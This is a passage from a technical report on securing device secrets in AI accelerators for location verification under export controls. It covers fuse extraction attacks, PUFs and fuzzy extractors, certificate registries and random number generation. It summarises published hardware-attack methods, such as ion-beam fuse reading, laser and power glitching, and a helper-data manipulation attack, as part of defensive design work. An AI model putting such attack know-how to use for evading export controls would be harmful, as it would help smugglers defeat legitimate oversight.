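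They spent three days and two test chips working out how the memory was arranged. After that, they needed only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours with the ion beam. The University of Washington rents such a machine with an operator to commercial users for $365 an hour, so five hours would cost $1,825, far less than the half-million dollars for imaging every bit.

The method shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring antifuses has blown. Storing opposite values in each pair makes every pair look the same, although the researchers expect to overcome this defence. They also expect the method to work on many other antifuse memories, but tested only this one.

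The attack also destroys the chip, so a smuggler would probably prefer attacks that leave it working. Several such attacks succeeded against the same microcontroller.

Raspberry Pi designed the chip, and its *Security through transparency* describes a public contest to extract a secret from it. The company offered $10,000, and when nobody won within a month, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline. Four entries succeeded, including the ion-beam attack. The other three disturbed the chip during operation, for instance by interrupting its power or firing a laser at it. One of these three opened a debug port that the fuses should have kept closed, and the other two made the chip run code without a valid signature. Separately, a team the company had hired used electromagnetic pulses to get past a memory lock.

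The chip had detectors for such disturbances, but Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well they worked and how much a laser attack would cost. These disturbance attacks all made the chip release data that its software was sometimes allowed to read, rather than reading the antifuses directly. This is a strong argument for letting only hardware read the secret, because opening a debug port or running rogue code would then not be enough to extract it.

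Other attacks read the secret while the chip is using it. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes a way to find keys with a laser without knowing the chip's layout. The method can't read a key in write-once memory, but it can read the key after the chip has decrypted it, so encrypting the stored key doesn't protect it. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) reports reading keys from battery-backed memory with laser equipment that cost about $100,000, down from $500,000 to $1 million. In *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM*, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods used an electron microscope to tell the 0s from the 1s in flash memory.

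None of these experiments used a leading-edge accelerator. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that someone with physical access could extract keys from Nvidia's GPUs, whose protections are not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. However, the extraction research they cite is on other chips. Smaller circuits and more layers of wiring should make an accelerator harder to attack than a 40 nm microcontroller, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much harder. A cautious specification writer would assume that a good laboratory can extract the secret from one accelerator, and would try to make sure that this doesn't help it extract the secret from another.

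### One secret per chip

Suppose a smuggler wants decoys for 10,000 accelerators. Extracting a secret costs him $3,000, and his laboratory can extract one a day. The table shows how much more money and time he needs if each accelerator has its own secret than if they all share one.

| | One secret for the whole product line | A different secret in each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Extractions needed | 1 | 10,000 |
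| Total cost | $3,000 | $30 million |
| Cost per decoy | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| Time for one laboratory | 1 day | 27 years |
| Accelerators lost if extraction destroys them | 1 | All 10,000 |

A shared secret would also hurt honest owners. If somebody posted it online, any computer could impersonate any accelerator in the product line, so the verifier could no longer trust any of them. If each chip has its own secret, the verifier only has to replace one registration when a secret is stolen.

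Separate secrets are necessary but may not be enough, because $3,000 is small compared with the price of an accelerator. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, since ten laboratories would need 2.7 years to process 10,000 accelerators, which would lose much of their value in the meantime.

Zonenberg and colleagues recommend a separate key for each device, or public-key cryptography, so that chips contain no valuable long-lived secrets. To check firmware, for example, a chip needs only the manufacturer's public key, which is useless to a thief, while the private key that signs new firmware stays with the manufacturer. Someone could still steal the private key and sign malicious firmware that every chip would accept. This is another reason to hide the device secret even from properly signed firmware.

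### Who could have kept a copy?

The simplest way to give a chip its secret is to inject it at the factory. A machine generates a random number and sends it to the chip, which burns it into its fuses. The machine is then supposed to delete its copy, but the verifier can't check that it did. The manufacturer might have kept a copy, as might the subcontractor who tested the chip, a dishonest employee, or a government with power over any of them. If these copies are stored together in a database, a single theft could expose the secrets of a million accelerators.

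Alternatively, the chip can generate its own secret from physical noise and burn it into the fuses, so that only a public key ever leaves the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers this the more secure method. If the design is sound, nobody has a copy of the secret. But if the random number generator is faulty, the secret may be guessable, and nobody can inspect it to find out. The manufacturer can at least check for duplicate public keys across chips, which would reveal the worst failures.

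On-chip generation leaves a different opportunity for fraud. A corrupt tester can't copy the secret, but he can replace the chip's public key with one of his own before it enters the manufacturer's records. A cheap computer holding the matching private key would then pass for the accelerator, while the real accelerator would fail every check. Someone else can easily detect the fraud by repeating the check soon afterwards. The company that mounts the chip on its board could send it a fresh nonce and verify the signature against the recorded key, and the exporter could do the same before shipping.

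On-chip generation is the better choice for accelerators, even if the landmarks use HMAC. HMAC strengthens the case for injection, because someone outside the chip needs a matching key anyway. But a chip that generated its own secret can prove its identity with its signature key and then agree on a separate HMAC key with each landmark, so nobody outside the chip needs the device secret.

### What secure programming costs

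Programming and testing chips in secure rooms can be expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a 2020 analysis by the chip maker Infineon, which considered doing these final steps in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor's site as part of a scheme to track chips. Erik Wood, a product-security director at the company, said this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. The rooms and machines cost more to use, and Infineon would have had to keep them fully occupied and commit to minimum quantities. It decided against the idea.

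An extra $3 for registration makes a $2 chip two and a half times as expensive, but it would add only 0.01% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Registering an accelerator would cost more than $3, because it takes longer to test and so would occupy the secure room for longer, and because the manufacturer would have fewer chips over which to spread the fixed costs. But even if the cost were a hundred times higher, at $300 per accelerator, it would add only 1% to the price. Infineon's figure also excludes the cost of the registry, which somebody has to keep accurate for years after the chip has left the factory.

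Infineon's approach is more relevant. Infineon puts a cryptographic key in each chip at the factory to protect the chip on its way to the customer. The customer then gets a certificate token online and uses it to take over the chip's root of trust and load their own keys and policies. The customer can also check that nobody has put anything unexpected in the chip's memory.

An accelerator could use a similar handover, except that the buyer must not be able to replace the identity key from the factory. Infineon's scheme protects the customer from everyone who handled the chip earlier, but a location check has to work even if the customer is a smuggler. The buyer should still be able to add keys for their own purposes.

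### Certificates and the registry

A verifier who receives a signed answer still has to know that the signing key belongs to a real accelerator. The manufacturer vouches for this with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the chip with a particular serial number. Nvidia, for example, already certifies the identity keys on its recent data-centre GPUs.

Manufacturers certify chips through a chain of keys. They keep a root key offline, in a vault, and use it only to certify the keys of individual factories or production lines. They then use those factory keys to certify individual chips. If factories signed every chip's certificate with the root key, it would be in constant use and fairly easy to steal. The verifier needs to trust only the root public key. It checks the root's signature on the factory's certificate, then the factory's signature on the chip's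 certificate, and finally the chip's signature on the nonce.

The chain also limits the damage from a stolen factory key. If ten factory keys cover 100,000 accelerators each and a thief steals one key, the manufacturer has to issue 100,000 new certificates instead of a million. Until someone notices the theft, though, the thief can certify accelerators that don't exist. The verifier should therefore accept a certified key only if the manufacturer also lists it as belonging to a chip it has made.

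A certificate shows who made the chip but not who owns it or where it should be, so a registry is needed to record those details. A useful entry would contain the serial number, the public key, the owner, the declared site and the date of the last successful check. The declared site is only the owner's claim until the chip responds from there, but the verifier can use it to choose landmarks and work out how quickly the chip should respond.

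No single organisation naturally has all this information. The manufacturer knows the public keys, the owner knows the site, and the Commerce Department knows which exports it has licensed. If everyone trusted the manufacturer, it could run the registry, and Petrie and Aarne point out that manufacturers typically provide the lists of public keys already. For international agreements, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list. Anyone could then compare the lists, and a public key that appeared in only one would be grounds for suspicion.

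If a key is stolen or a chip leaves service, the verifier has to revoke the key, which means it stops accepting the key's signatures. This is easier here than on the web, where news of a revoked certificate has to reach millions of browsers. A landmark can look up the key in the registry before each check. But revocation only changes the registry and doesn't stop an accelerator in Shanghai from computing, so the verifier also has to make the owner explain what happened.

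### Resale, repair and retirement

A smuggler can use any legitimate reason for a chip to stop responding as an excuse. The safeguards in this table are suggestions, not part of any existing scheme.

| Event | Change in the registry | How a smuggler could use it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | New owner and site | He sells to a shell company, which disappears | The seller stays responsible until the chip answers from its new site |
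| Repair | Temporary absence | He says a smuggled accelerator is away for repair | The repairer confirms its arrival, and the absence has a time limit |
| Failure | Chip withdrawn, replacement added | He reports a working accelerator as dead | The manufacturer gets the dead chip back before it sends a replacement |
| Stolen key | Key revoked, new key added | His decoy answers until someone discovers the theft | An inspector sees the accelerator before the registry accepts a new key |
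| Retirement | Key revoked permanently | He sells working accelerators as scrap | The owner disables or destroys them in front of a witness |

Registration has to account for repairs, because technicians often replace parts. If they move the accelerator die to a new circuit board, the die's identity should move with it. If they replace the die, the repaired board needs a new registration, even if it has the same serial-number sticker.

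False reports of failure could be a serious loophole. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators and 5% of them fail each year. If nobody examines the failed chips, the company can report about 500 working accelerators as failed every year without arousing suspicion. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $15 million. Asking for the failed chips back closes the loophole, but some of them will be too badly damaged to sign a nonce. The manufacturer then needs another way to identify them, such as reading the serial number from the fuses in a laboratory.

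Semiconductor Engineering quotes Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warning that someone could extract the identifiers from a decommissioned chip and use them to impersonate a CPU or GPU. Revoking the chip's key before disposal prevents a decoy from using the stolen identity.

The larger problem is that a retired accelerator may still work. Owners often replace accelerators because newer ones are more efficient, and a smuggler's customers may still want the old ones. Petrie and Aarne propose, as a response to tampering, spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through an accelerator so that blowing them would disable it permanently. The same method could disable retired accelerators, but designers would have to include the antifuses from the start. An accelerator without them will keep working until somebody physically destroys it.

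## Deriving the secret from a physically unclonable function

Fuses hold a secret even when the chip is unpowered, so an attacker in a laboratory has unlimited time to read them. A chip that uses a physically unclonable function (PUF) has no stored secret to read. Each time it starts, it derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that it measures in itself, and it loses the key when the power goes off.

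Schrijen and van der Leest (2012), in *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, trace physically unclonable functions to 2001, when Pappu shone a laser into bubble-filled epoxy and used the scattered light as a fingerprint. Researchers applied the idea to silicon in 2002, and in 2007 Guajardo and colleagues proposed using static random-access memory (SRAM). SRAM is the fast working memory on every processor die, so an accelerator needs no new kind of component.

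### Why a memory cell keeps starting at the same value

An SRAM cell contains two inverters connected in a loop. An inverter outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when its input is 1. The loop can therefore settle in two states, with the first inverter at 1 and the second at 0, or the reverse. A processor stores a bit by forcing the cell into one of these states. At power-up, before anything has been written to the cell, both outputs start to rise together, and whichever gets ahead drives the other back to 0.

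Which inverter wins depends mainly on threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct. Each inverter has a transistor that pulls its output up, and the one with the lower threshold conducts first. Designers draw the two transistors identically, but manufacturing always leaves a random, permanent mismatch between their thresholds. A cell with a large mismatch therefore starts at the same value every time.

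When a cell's transistors happen to match closely, electrical noise determines its start-up value. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) found in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* that about 86% of cells gave the same value in 1,000 consecutive start-ups. Most of the others gave one value more often than the other.

Temperature changes the thresholds, which can make a nearly balanced cell settle the other way. Supply voltage matters much less, because the cell settles before the voltage has finished rising. Schrijen and van der Leest varied it by 10% in each direction and saw almost no effect.

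Ageing also brings cells closer to balance. When a cell holds its start-up value, the transistor with the lower threshold conducts. Conducting slowly raises that threshold, so the gap between the two transistors shrinks. Wang and colleagues switched 16 small circuit boards on and off about 11 million times each over two years. The share of cells that differed from the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. At that rate, it would reach about 5% after ten years.

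Accelerators run much hotter than those boards, and heat speeds up this kind of ageing. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier high-temperature test, meant to simulate years of use, in which the error rate rose from 5.3% to 7.2%. Storing the opposite of each start-up value should widen the gap instead of closing it. But the opposite values reveal the secret as fully as the originals do, so they can be stored only in protected memory.

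### A single key or many answers

An SRAM PUF produces one pattern, from which the chip makes one key. Other PUFs take an input, called a challenge, and give a different response to each. In an arbiter PUF, two copies of a signal race through a chain of switches, and the response shows which copy arrived first. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, so a chain of 64 switches accepts 2^64 challenges. Researchers call PUFs with a huge number of challenges "strong" and the rest "weak", regardless of how secure they are.

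A landmark could check location without cryptography by sending a strong PUF a challenge in place of a nonce, but an owner could defeat this check by modelling the PUF. All the responses depend on the same few delays in the chain, so a machine-learning program trained on enough responses can predict the others. An owner in Tokyo could collect responses for weeks, load the resulting model into a cheap computer that answers the landmark from there, and ship the accelerator to Shanghai.

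The landmark would also need a list of correct responses, recorded in advance, and that list would be valuable to an attacker. Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026) describe a way to get many responses from ordinary SRAM in *DUFT*. Their server stores the responses unencrypted, and they acknowledge that anyone who broke into it would expose every session key that depended on an unused response.

A weak PUF is the better choice for location attestation. It supplies the device secret, and the rest of the scheme is standard cryptography. Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, point out that weak PUFs are less vulnerable to attackers predicting their responses, which are few and usually stay inside the chip.

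Sisinni and colleagues use ring oscillators instead of SRAM. A ring oscillator is a loop of inverters that switches back and forth continuously. Loops with the same design run at slightly different speeds, and comparing them in pairs gives the bits. Their processor derives its device secret this way at every start-up, as the input to the DICE standard, and takes less than 1% longer to start. The advantage of SRAM is that chip makers get it working on every new process anyway.

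### What the measurements show

A good PUF gives nearly the same reading each time on one chip and unrelated readings on different chips. The error rate is the share of cells whose values differ from the chip's first reading, and it should be close to zero. The difference between chips is the share of cells in which two chips disagree, and it should be close to 50%, as it would be for two series of coin tosses.

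Cryptographers use min-entropy to measure how hard a pattern is to guess, which neither percentage shows. If an attacker's best guess is right with probability P, the min-entropy is −log₂ P bits. A cell that starts at 1 in exactly half of all chips has 1 bit of min-entropy. A cell that starts at 1 in 63% of chips has 0.67 bits, because an attacker who guesses 1 is right 63% of the time.

| Measurements | Memories tested | Error rate | Difference between chips | Min-entropy per cell |
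|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrijen and van der Leest, seven types made on 65 to 180 nm processes | 8 to 40 of each | 2.8–4.8% at 20°C, 6.0–14.8% at −40°C, 6.5–10.5% at 80°C | 45–50% | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, a microcontroller | 16 | 2.5% when new, 3.0% after two years | 47% | 0.65 |
| Imam and colleagues, a separate memory chip | 32 | 2.5% | 41% | 0.38 |
| Imam and colleagues, a microcontroller | 28 | 3.7% | 42% | 0.45 |

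The error rates in the first row are averages for each type of memory. The worst single reading was 20.5%, at 80°C. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) reports that the noise of most SRAM is well under 10% but can be higher when temperatures vary. No data centre gets down to −40°C, so 10% is a reasonably cautious error rate to assume for an accelerator.

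The min-entropy figures are more worrying. On Wang and colleagues' boards, 62.7% of cells started at 1, which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. The rest is about as large as expected for an estimate from only 16 chips. Imam and colleagues attribute their low values to a poor sample of chips that shared variations, and advise designers to measure their own hardware.

Accelerator designers would certainly have to test their own chips, because the memories in these three papers come from much older manufacturing processes than the 5 to 3 nm ones used for leading accelerators. Two of the papers also come from employees of Intrinsic-ID, which sold SRAM PUFs. *Estimation during Design Phases of Suitable SRAM Cells for PUF Applications* (Alheyasat, Torrens and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the share of reliable cells before manufacture, but that can't replace testing finished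 chips at different temperatures.

### Turning a noisy reading into an exact key

A cryptographic key must be exactly right, because a single wrong bit gives a completely different tag. The chip must therefore correct errors in its readings without storing the correct values. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard theory. A fuzzy extractor uses public data, called helper data, to turn a noisy reading into an exact, nearly uniform key.

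The usual method, the code-offset construction, uses an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit strings (codewords) that all differ from one another in many places. If a few bits of a codeword change, the original is still the nearest codeword, so a decoder can recover it.

The factory has the chip carry out enrolment once:

1. The chip reads its SRAM cells at start-up. Call the reading w.
2. It picks a codeword c at random.
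3. It combines the two with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The result, s = w ⊕ c, is the helper data, which the chip can store anywhere.
4. It hashes w to get the key, and then erases w and c.

At every later start-up, the chip reconstructs the key:

1. It reads the cells again and gets w′, which differs from w in a few places.
2. It computes w′ ⊕ s. The result is c with errors in those same places.
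3. The decoder finds the nearest codeword, which is c.
4. The chip computes c ⊕ s, which gives back w exactly, and hashes it to get the same key.

Suppose a code has only two codewords, 000 and 111. The cells read 101 at enrolment and the chip picks 111, so the helper data is 101 ⊕ 111 = 010. At the next reading, the last cell flips and the chip reads 100. It computes 100 ⊕ 010 = 110, takes a majority vote to get 111, and computes 111 ⊕ 010 = 101, which is the original reading.

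An attacker who sees the helper data 010 knows that the cells read either 101 or 010. This narrows eight possibilities to two, so he has learned two of the three bits of information. If he also knows that 70% of cells start at 1, he will guess 101 and be right 70% of the time.

Dodis and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss. For n cells with min-entropy h each, and a code whose codewords carry k bits of information,

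**remaining min-entropy ≥ hn − (n − k).**

If the cells are independent, they supply hn bits, and choosing a codeword adds k random bits. Publishing the helper data reveals at most n bits, so at least hn + k − n bits remain. In the small example with perfectly random cells, h is 1, n is 3 and k is 1, so 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit remains.

### How many cells a 256-bit key needs

Suppose that 10% of cells are wrong at each start-up, independently of one another. The simplest code repeats each bit seven times and takes a majority vote. The vote goes wrong if at least four of the seven cells are wrong:

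35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027.

A 256-bit key works only if every bit is correct. With an error rate of 0.27% per bit, the probability of that is 0.9973²⁵⁶, or about 50%, so about half of all start-ups would fail.

A second code, such as one from the widely used BCH family, can correct the errors that remain. BCH(255,131) has 255-bit codewords that carry 131 bits of information. Any two codewords differ in at least 37 places, so the decoder can correct up to 18 errors. The chip repeats each of the 255 bits seven times, which takes 1,785 cells. After majority voting, a block contains 0.7 errors on average, and the chance of more than 18 is about 2 in 10²¹.

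With n = 1,785 and k = 131, the helper data could reveal 1,654 bits. If h is 0.98, the cells contain 1,749 bits of entropy, so each block guarantees about 95. Two blocks guarantee 191 bits and three guarantee 286, so a 256-bit secret needs three blocks, or 5,355 cells, which is less than a kilobyte of SRAM.

Strictly speaking, three blocks aren't enough. Dodis and colleagues' full theorem subtracts a further 2 log₂(1/ε) − 2 bits for turning the corrected reading into a nearly uniform key, where ε measures how far from uniform the key may be. With their suggested ε of 2⁻⁸⁰, the loss is 158 bits, which raises the requirement to five blocks. Many designers, including Imam and colleagues, avoid this loss by using an ordinary hash function and assuming that it behaves ideally. This assumption seems reasonable.

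If h is 0.9, the cells supply only 1,606 bits, fewer than the 1,654 that the helper data could reveal. The bound then guarantees nothing, and adding more blocks doesn't help. This code needs so much public helper data that a small drop in cell quality removes the guarantee.

That doesn't mean an attacker can find the key. If the cells are independent and their only fault is that 53.6% of them start at 1, which gives an h of 0.9, an exact count of the information the repetition code reveals shows that at least 77 bits per block remain, so four blocks would be enough. But this count relies on knowing precisely what is wrong with the cells, and it no longer holds if neighbouring cells also influence each other. With 62.7% of cells starting at 1, as in Wang and colleagues' boards, even the exact count guarantees nothing.

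The table shows what each code costs. It again assumes independent errors.

| Code | Cells per block | Bits the helper data could give away | Smallest h that guarantees anything | Blocks that fail at 3% errors | Blocks that fail at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevenfold repetition | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.003% | 0.27% |
| BCH(255,131) | 255 | 124 | 0.49 | 0.03% | 93% |
| Both | 1,785 | 1,654 | 0.93 | Practically none | Practically none |

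The repetition code uses up the entropy. If a designer can reduce the error rate to 3%, a BCH code alone is nearly reliable enough, and it works with cells that have much less entropy. At an h of 0.65, each block of 255 cells guarantees about 42 bits, so seven blocks yield a 256-bit secret. About one start-up in 500 would fail, and the chip could then switch the memory off and try again.

Using only stable cells is one way to reduce errors. The factory reads each chip many times and records which cells are stable, without recording their values. Imam and colleagues do this at the highest temperature they expect, because more cells become unstable as the chip warms. They keep 54 of every 96 cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that a strict enough selection made errors rare enough for a Hamming code, which corrects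 only one error per block.

Designers can also remove bias. The classic method takes cells in pairs, discards pairs whose values match, and keeps the first bit of each remaining pair. If both cells in a pair have the same probability of starting at 1, then 01 and 10 are equally likely, so the bits that remain are unbiased. This wastes most of the cells, but SRAM is cheap.

The assumption that errors are independent also needs checking. Imam and colleagues counted errors in blocks of their microcontroller's memory and found an average of 9.55 per block, with a standard deviation of 6.87. Independent errors would have given a standard deviation of about 3. They wanted a margin of six standard deviations above the average, so their code has to correct 51 errors per block instead of about 29. A code designed from the average error rate alone, assuming independence, would have failed far more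 often than expected.

Schrijen and van der Leest designed a code for the worst case in their measurements. It corrects error rates of up to 21% by combining elevenfold repetition with three BCH blocks, and yields a 128-bit key from about a kilobyte of SRAM, with fewer than one failure in a billion. They estimated the entropy from how far software could compress the readings, which measures the average but doesn't limit the chance that an attacker's best guess is right. By the bound above, their code guarantees 128 bits only if h is at least 0.974. One of their seven memories started at 1 in 42% of cells, so its h is at most about 0.79. Their design shows that error correction can work on very noisy memory, but not that the key is always hard to guess.

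### Cloning and attacks on the helper data

"Unclonable" means that nobody, including the manufacturer, can deliberately make a second chip with the same mismatches. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a smuggler who obtains the 256-bit key can use it on any cheap computer without copying the chip.

The owner can attack the chip through its helper data, which is public and may be stored in ordinary flash memory on the board, where he can change it. He can add errors until the decoder can only just correct them, then make one more change whose effect depends on a secret bit. He learns the bit from whether the chip still starts correctly. He can repeat this for as many bits as he needs, because he can restart his own accelerator as often as he likes.

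The remedy is to make the chip reject altered helper data. *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Authenticated Key Agreement from Close Secrets* (Dodis, Katz and colleagues, 2010) analyses constructions that remain secure even if an adversary controls the public message. More simply, the factory can burn a hash of the helper data into the accelerator's fuses, and the chip can check the data against that hash before using it.

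Repeated enrolment is another weakness. Each enrolment produces new helper data from a slightly different reading of the same cells, and someone who compares several versions can learn more than from any one of them. According to *Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions*, most fuzzy extractors are not safe to reuse in this way. The factory should therefore enrol each chip once and then blow a fuse that disables enrolment.

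Finally, the decoder handles the secret every time the chip starts, and its power use or radio emissions may reveal part of the secret. The decoder needs the same protection against leaks as the circuit that computes the tags.

### When a PUF is worth adding to fuses

The main benefit of a PUF is that it protects the secret while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne describe PUFs as a way to provide a lasting secret that scanning equipment can't passively measure. An attacker using the ion-beam method that works on antifuses would find no stored key in an SRAM PUF.

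This advantage disappears once the chip has power. The start-up values sit in ordinary memory cells, the corrected reading passes through the decoder, and the finished key goes to the circuit that uses it. An attacker with a laser or a probe can target any of these. The thermal laser attack on battery-backed memory read very similar cells, though on far older processes. The chip should overwrite the start-up values as soon as it has read them, but they reappear at every start-up.

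Imam and colleagues describe this problem in their prototype. Other researchers had already used voltage disturbances to reopen the debug port on the same model of microcontroller. The prototype corrects its readings in software, so anyone who reopened the port could see the intermediate values. Imam and colleagues therefore present it as a proof of concept and not as a secure device.

Vendors make stronger claims. Writing for the chip-design company Synopsys, Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons (2026) say in *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* that the company's PUF keys are "nearly impossible to be cloned, extracted, or stolen", even with physical access. They also say that the technology works on any manufacturing process, has been tested from −40 to 150°C, and is in more than 1.5 billion devices. If that number is right, it is good evidence that SRAM PUFs are reliable enough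 for commercial use. It is much weaker evidence that the keys are hard to steal, because few of those devices belonged to someone with a laboratory and a reason to attack them.

The attack that a PUF prevents is the least useful one to a smuggler, because it destroys the accelerator. A smuggler would rather attack the chip while it is running, and a PUF does little to prevent that.

It makes more sense to use the PUF to supply the key that encrypts the secret in the fuses, because each chip then has a different encryption key and does not store it.

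The table compares this combination with either method alone.

| | Fuses or antifuses only | PUF only | Secret in fuses, encrypted with a PUF key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory examines the unpowered chip | It can read the secret | It finds no stored secret | It finds only encrypted data |
| Laboratory attacks the chip while it runs | It may get the secret | It may get the secret | It may get the secret |
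| Factory keeps a copy | Possible if the factory injects the secret | Unlikely if the chip enrols itself and hides the reading | Possible if the factory injects the secret |
| Chip erases the secret after tampering | It blows the remaining fuses | It can't, because the mismatches remain | It blows the remaining fuses |
| Chip needs a new secret | It uses spare fuses | It needs another stored value | It uses spare fuses |
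| Key is wrong at start-up | Very rarely | Depends on errors and ageing | Depends on errors and ageing |

A PUF alone is a poor choice for an accelerator, mainly because the chip can't erase or replace the PUF's mismatches. Deleting the helper data stops the chip from reconstructing the key, but an attacker who kept a copy of that data can put it back.

A PUF doesn't save any permanent memory either. In the three-block example, the helper data is 5,355 bits, about 21 times the size of the secret. A 16-kilobit antifuse memory like TSMC's can hold it. If the designer puts the helper data on the board instead, the die still needs fuses to store the hash that protects it.

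The combination takes up little silicon, and reconstruction happens at start-up, so it adds nothing to the round-trip time. Its main drawback is that reconstruction can fail. An accelerator that can't reconstruct its key can't answer the landmark, and the verifier can't tell it from one that is in Shanghai. If a manufacturer used the three-block code and a chip reached 20.5% errors, the worst reading in Schrijen and van der Leest's tests, about 0.8% of the chip's start-ups would fail. In a data centre with 10,000 such chips, a single power cut would leave about 80 of them unable to answer until they tried again.

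Adding a PUF therefore makes sense if the manufacturer has measured error rates and min-entropy on its own process and has already protected the key in use. If it can make only one of these improvements, it should protect the key in use, because a smuggler is more likely to attack there.

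## Generating random numbers the chip and the verifier can rely on

The security module also needs numbers that nobody can predict, because an attacker who can guess a secret doesn't need to extract it. Location attestation uses up to five kinds of random value. The table shows what an owner could do with each if he could predict it, again assuming he has moved an accelerator from Tokyo to Shanghai and left a decoy behind.

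| Random value | Who makes it | What it is for | What the owner could do if he predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's nonce | The landmark, for every timed challenge | Shows the landmark that the answer is new | Compute the answer in Shanghai in advance and load it into the decoy |
| Chip's nonce | The chip, for every session | Shows the chip that the landmark's messages are new | Collect a message from the landmark early and pass it off to the chip as new |
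| Session key | The chip and the landmark, which each contribute a random value | Authenticates the answers in one series of checks | Work out the key and give it to the decoy |
| Signature nonce | The chip, for every signature | Hides the private key | Calculate the private key from one signature |
| Device secret | The chip, once, unless the factory injects it | Produces the chip's other keys | Calculate all of those keys |

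A random nonce can still be too short. Suppose the landmark sends 32-bit nonces and the chip always uses the same key. Before shipping the accelerator, the owner could feed it all 4.3 billion possible nonces and record the answers. At 10,000 answers a second this would take five days, and the 32-byte answers would take up 137 GB on a disk in Tokyo. With 128-bit nonces, the table would be too large to build.

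The landmark can't make up for a bad random number generator in the chip. Two parties usually agree on a session key by the Diffie–Hellman method, and anyone who knows either party's random value can calculate the key from the messages they exchange.

The device secret is the most serious case. If a faulty generator produced a 256-bit secret with only 32 bits of unpredictability, the owner could try every possibility and compare the resulting public key with the one on the chip's certificate. A computer that tests 100,000 candidates a second would finish in 12 hours.

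### From physical noise to random numbers

Software alone can't produce unpredictable numbers, so a true random number generator starts with physical noise. The US standard for such generators is the SP 800-90 series from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Part A covers the algorithms that stretch a short random seed into many numbers, Part B covers noise sources, and Part C covers how to combine the two.

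The current version of Part A dates from 2015, Part B from 2018 and Part C from September 2025. NIST (2025) plans to add another algorithm to Part A, and the ICMC conference listing *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026) shows that the revision was still under way in April 2026.

A common noise source is a ring oscillator, whose switching times vary slightly because of heat in the circuit. The chip samples the oscillator at intervals, and each sample gives a 0 or a 1. The unstable cells in an SRAM PUF can also supply noise. The raw bits are usually biased or related to one another, so designers rate the source by its min-entropy per sample, H. A source of independent bits that outputs 1 about 70.7% of the time has an H of 0.5.

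The next stage, conditioning, compresses many raw bits into fewer, less predictable ones. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes an open design that collects 512 four-bit samples and uses the SHA-3 hash function to compress these 2,048 bits into a 384-bit seed. If each raw bit has 0.5 bits of min-entropy, the input contains 1,024 bits of min-entropy, more than enough for the seed.

McKay (2026) stresses in *Getting Randomness Right* that conditioning can't increase entropy. If the noise source produced less than about 0.19 bits of entropy per raw bit, the input to OpenTitan's conditioning step would contain less than 384 bits of entropy. The seed would look as random as before but be easier to guess.

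Finally, a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG) turns the seed into as many numbers as the chip needs. It keeps a secret internal state, which it updates after each request. NIST approves three designs, one based on a hash function, one on HMAC and one on a block cipher. All three protect earlier outputs if someone captures the state, so an owner who did so couldn't recover past session keys. The owner could still predict future keys until the chip reseeded the generator with fresh noise.

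Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, define four ways to put the stages together:

- RBG1 gets a seed once from another device and can never reseed. Anyone who kept a copy of the seed could predict every number the chip ever produced.
- RBG2 has its own noise source and can reseed from it.
- RBG3 adds fresh entropy to every output.
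- RBGC lets one generator seed another on the same computing platform.

An accelerator's security module should use RBG2 with a dedicated physical noise source, and reseed before creating each important key. RBG3 would also work, but location attestation doesn't need fresh entropy in every output. RBGC would make the module depend on a generator elsewhere in the machine, possibly one the owner controls.

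Collecting noise can be slow. OpenTitan's designers assume about 50,000 raw bits a second for one of their chips, so 2,048 bits take 41 ms. If an accelerator waited that long after the landmark started its clock, the delay would add 4,100 km to the radius. In its integration specification for Caliptra, the industry group CHIPS Alliance expects over 400,000 samples a second on more advanced processes. At that rate, 512 samples would still take 1.3 ms and add about 130 km. The chip should therefore have its random numbers ready before the timed exchange begins.

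### Testing the noise source

A noise source can get stuck or lose entropy as it ages, and conditioning would hide the fault. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) therefore requires health tests on the samples before they are conditioned. The chip must test at least 1,024 consecutive samples at start-up, keep testing while the source is running, and be able to repeat the start-up tests on request.

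The simplest continuous test, the repetition count test, raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row. A source with min-entropy H outputs its likeliest value with probability 2^−H. After any sample, the chance that the next C − 1 samples all match it is therefore at most 2^(−H(C − 1)), if the samples are independent. The designer picks an acceptable false-alarm probability, α, and uses the smallest C that keeps the chance at or below α:

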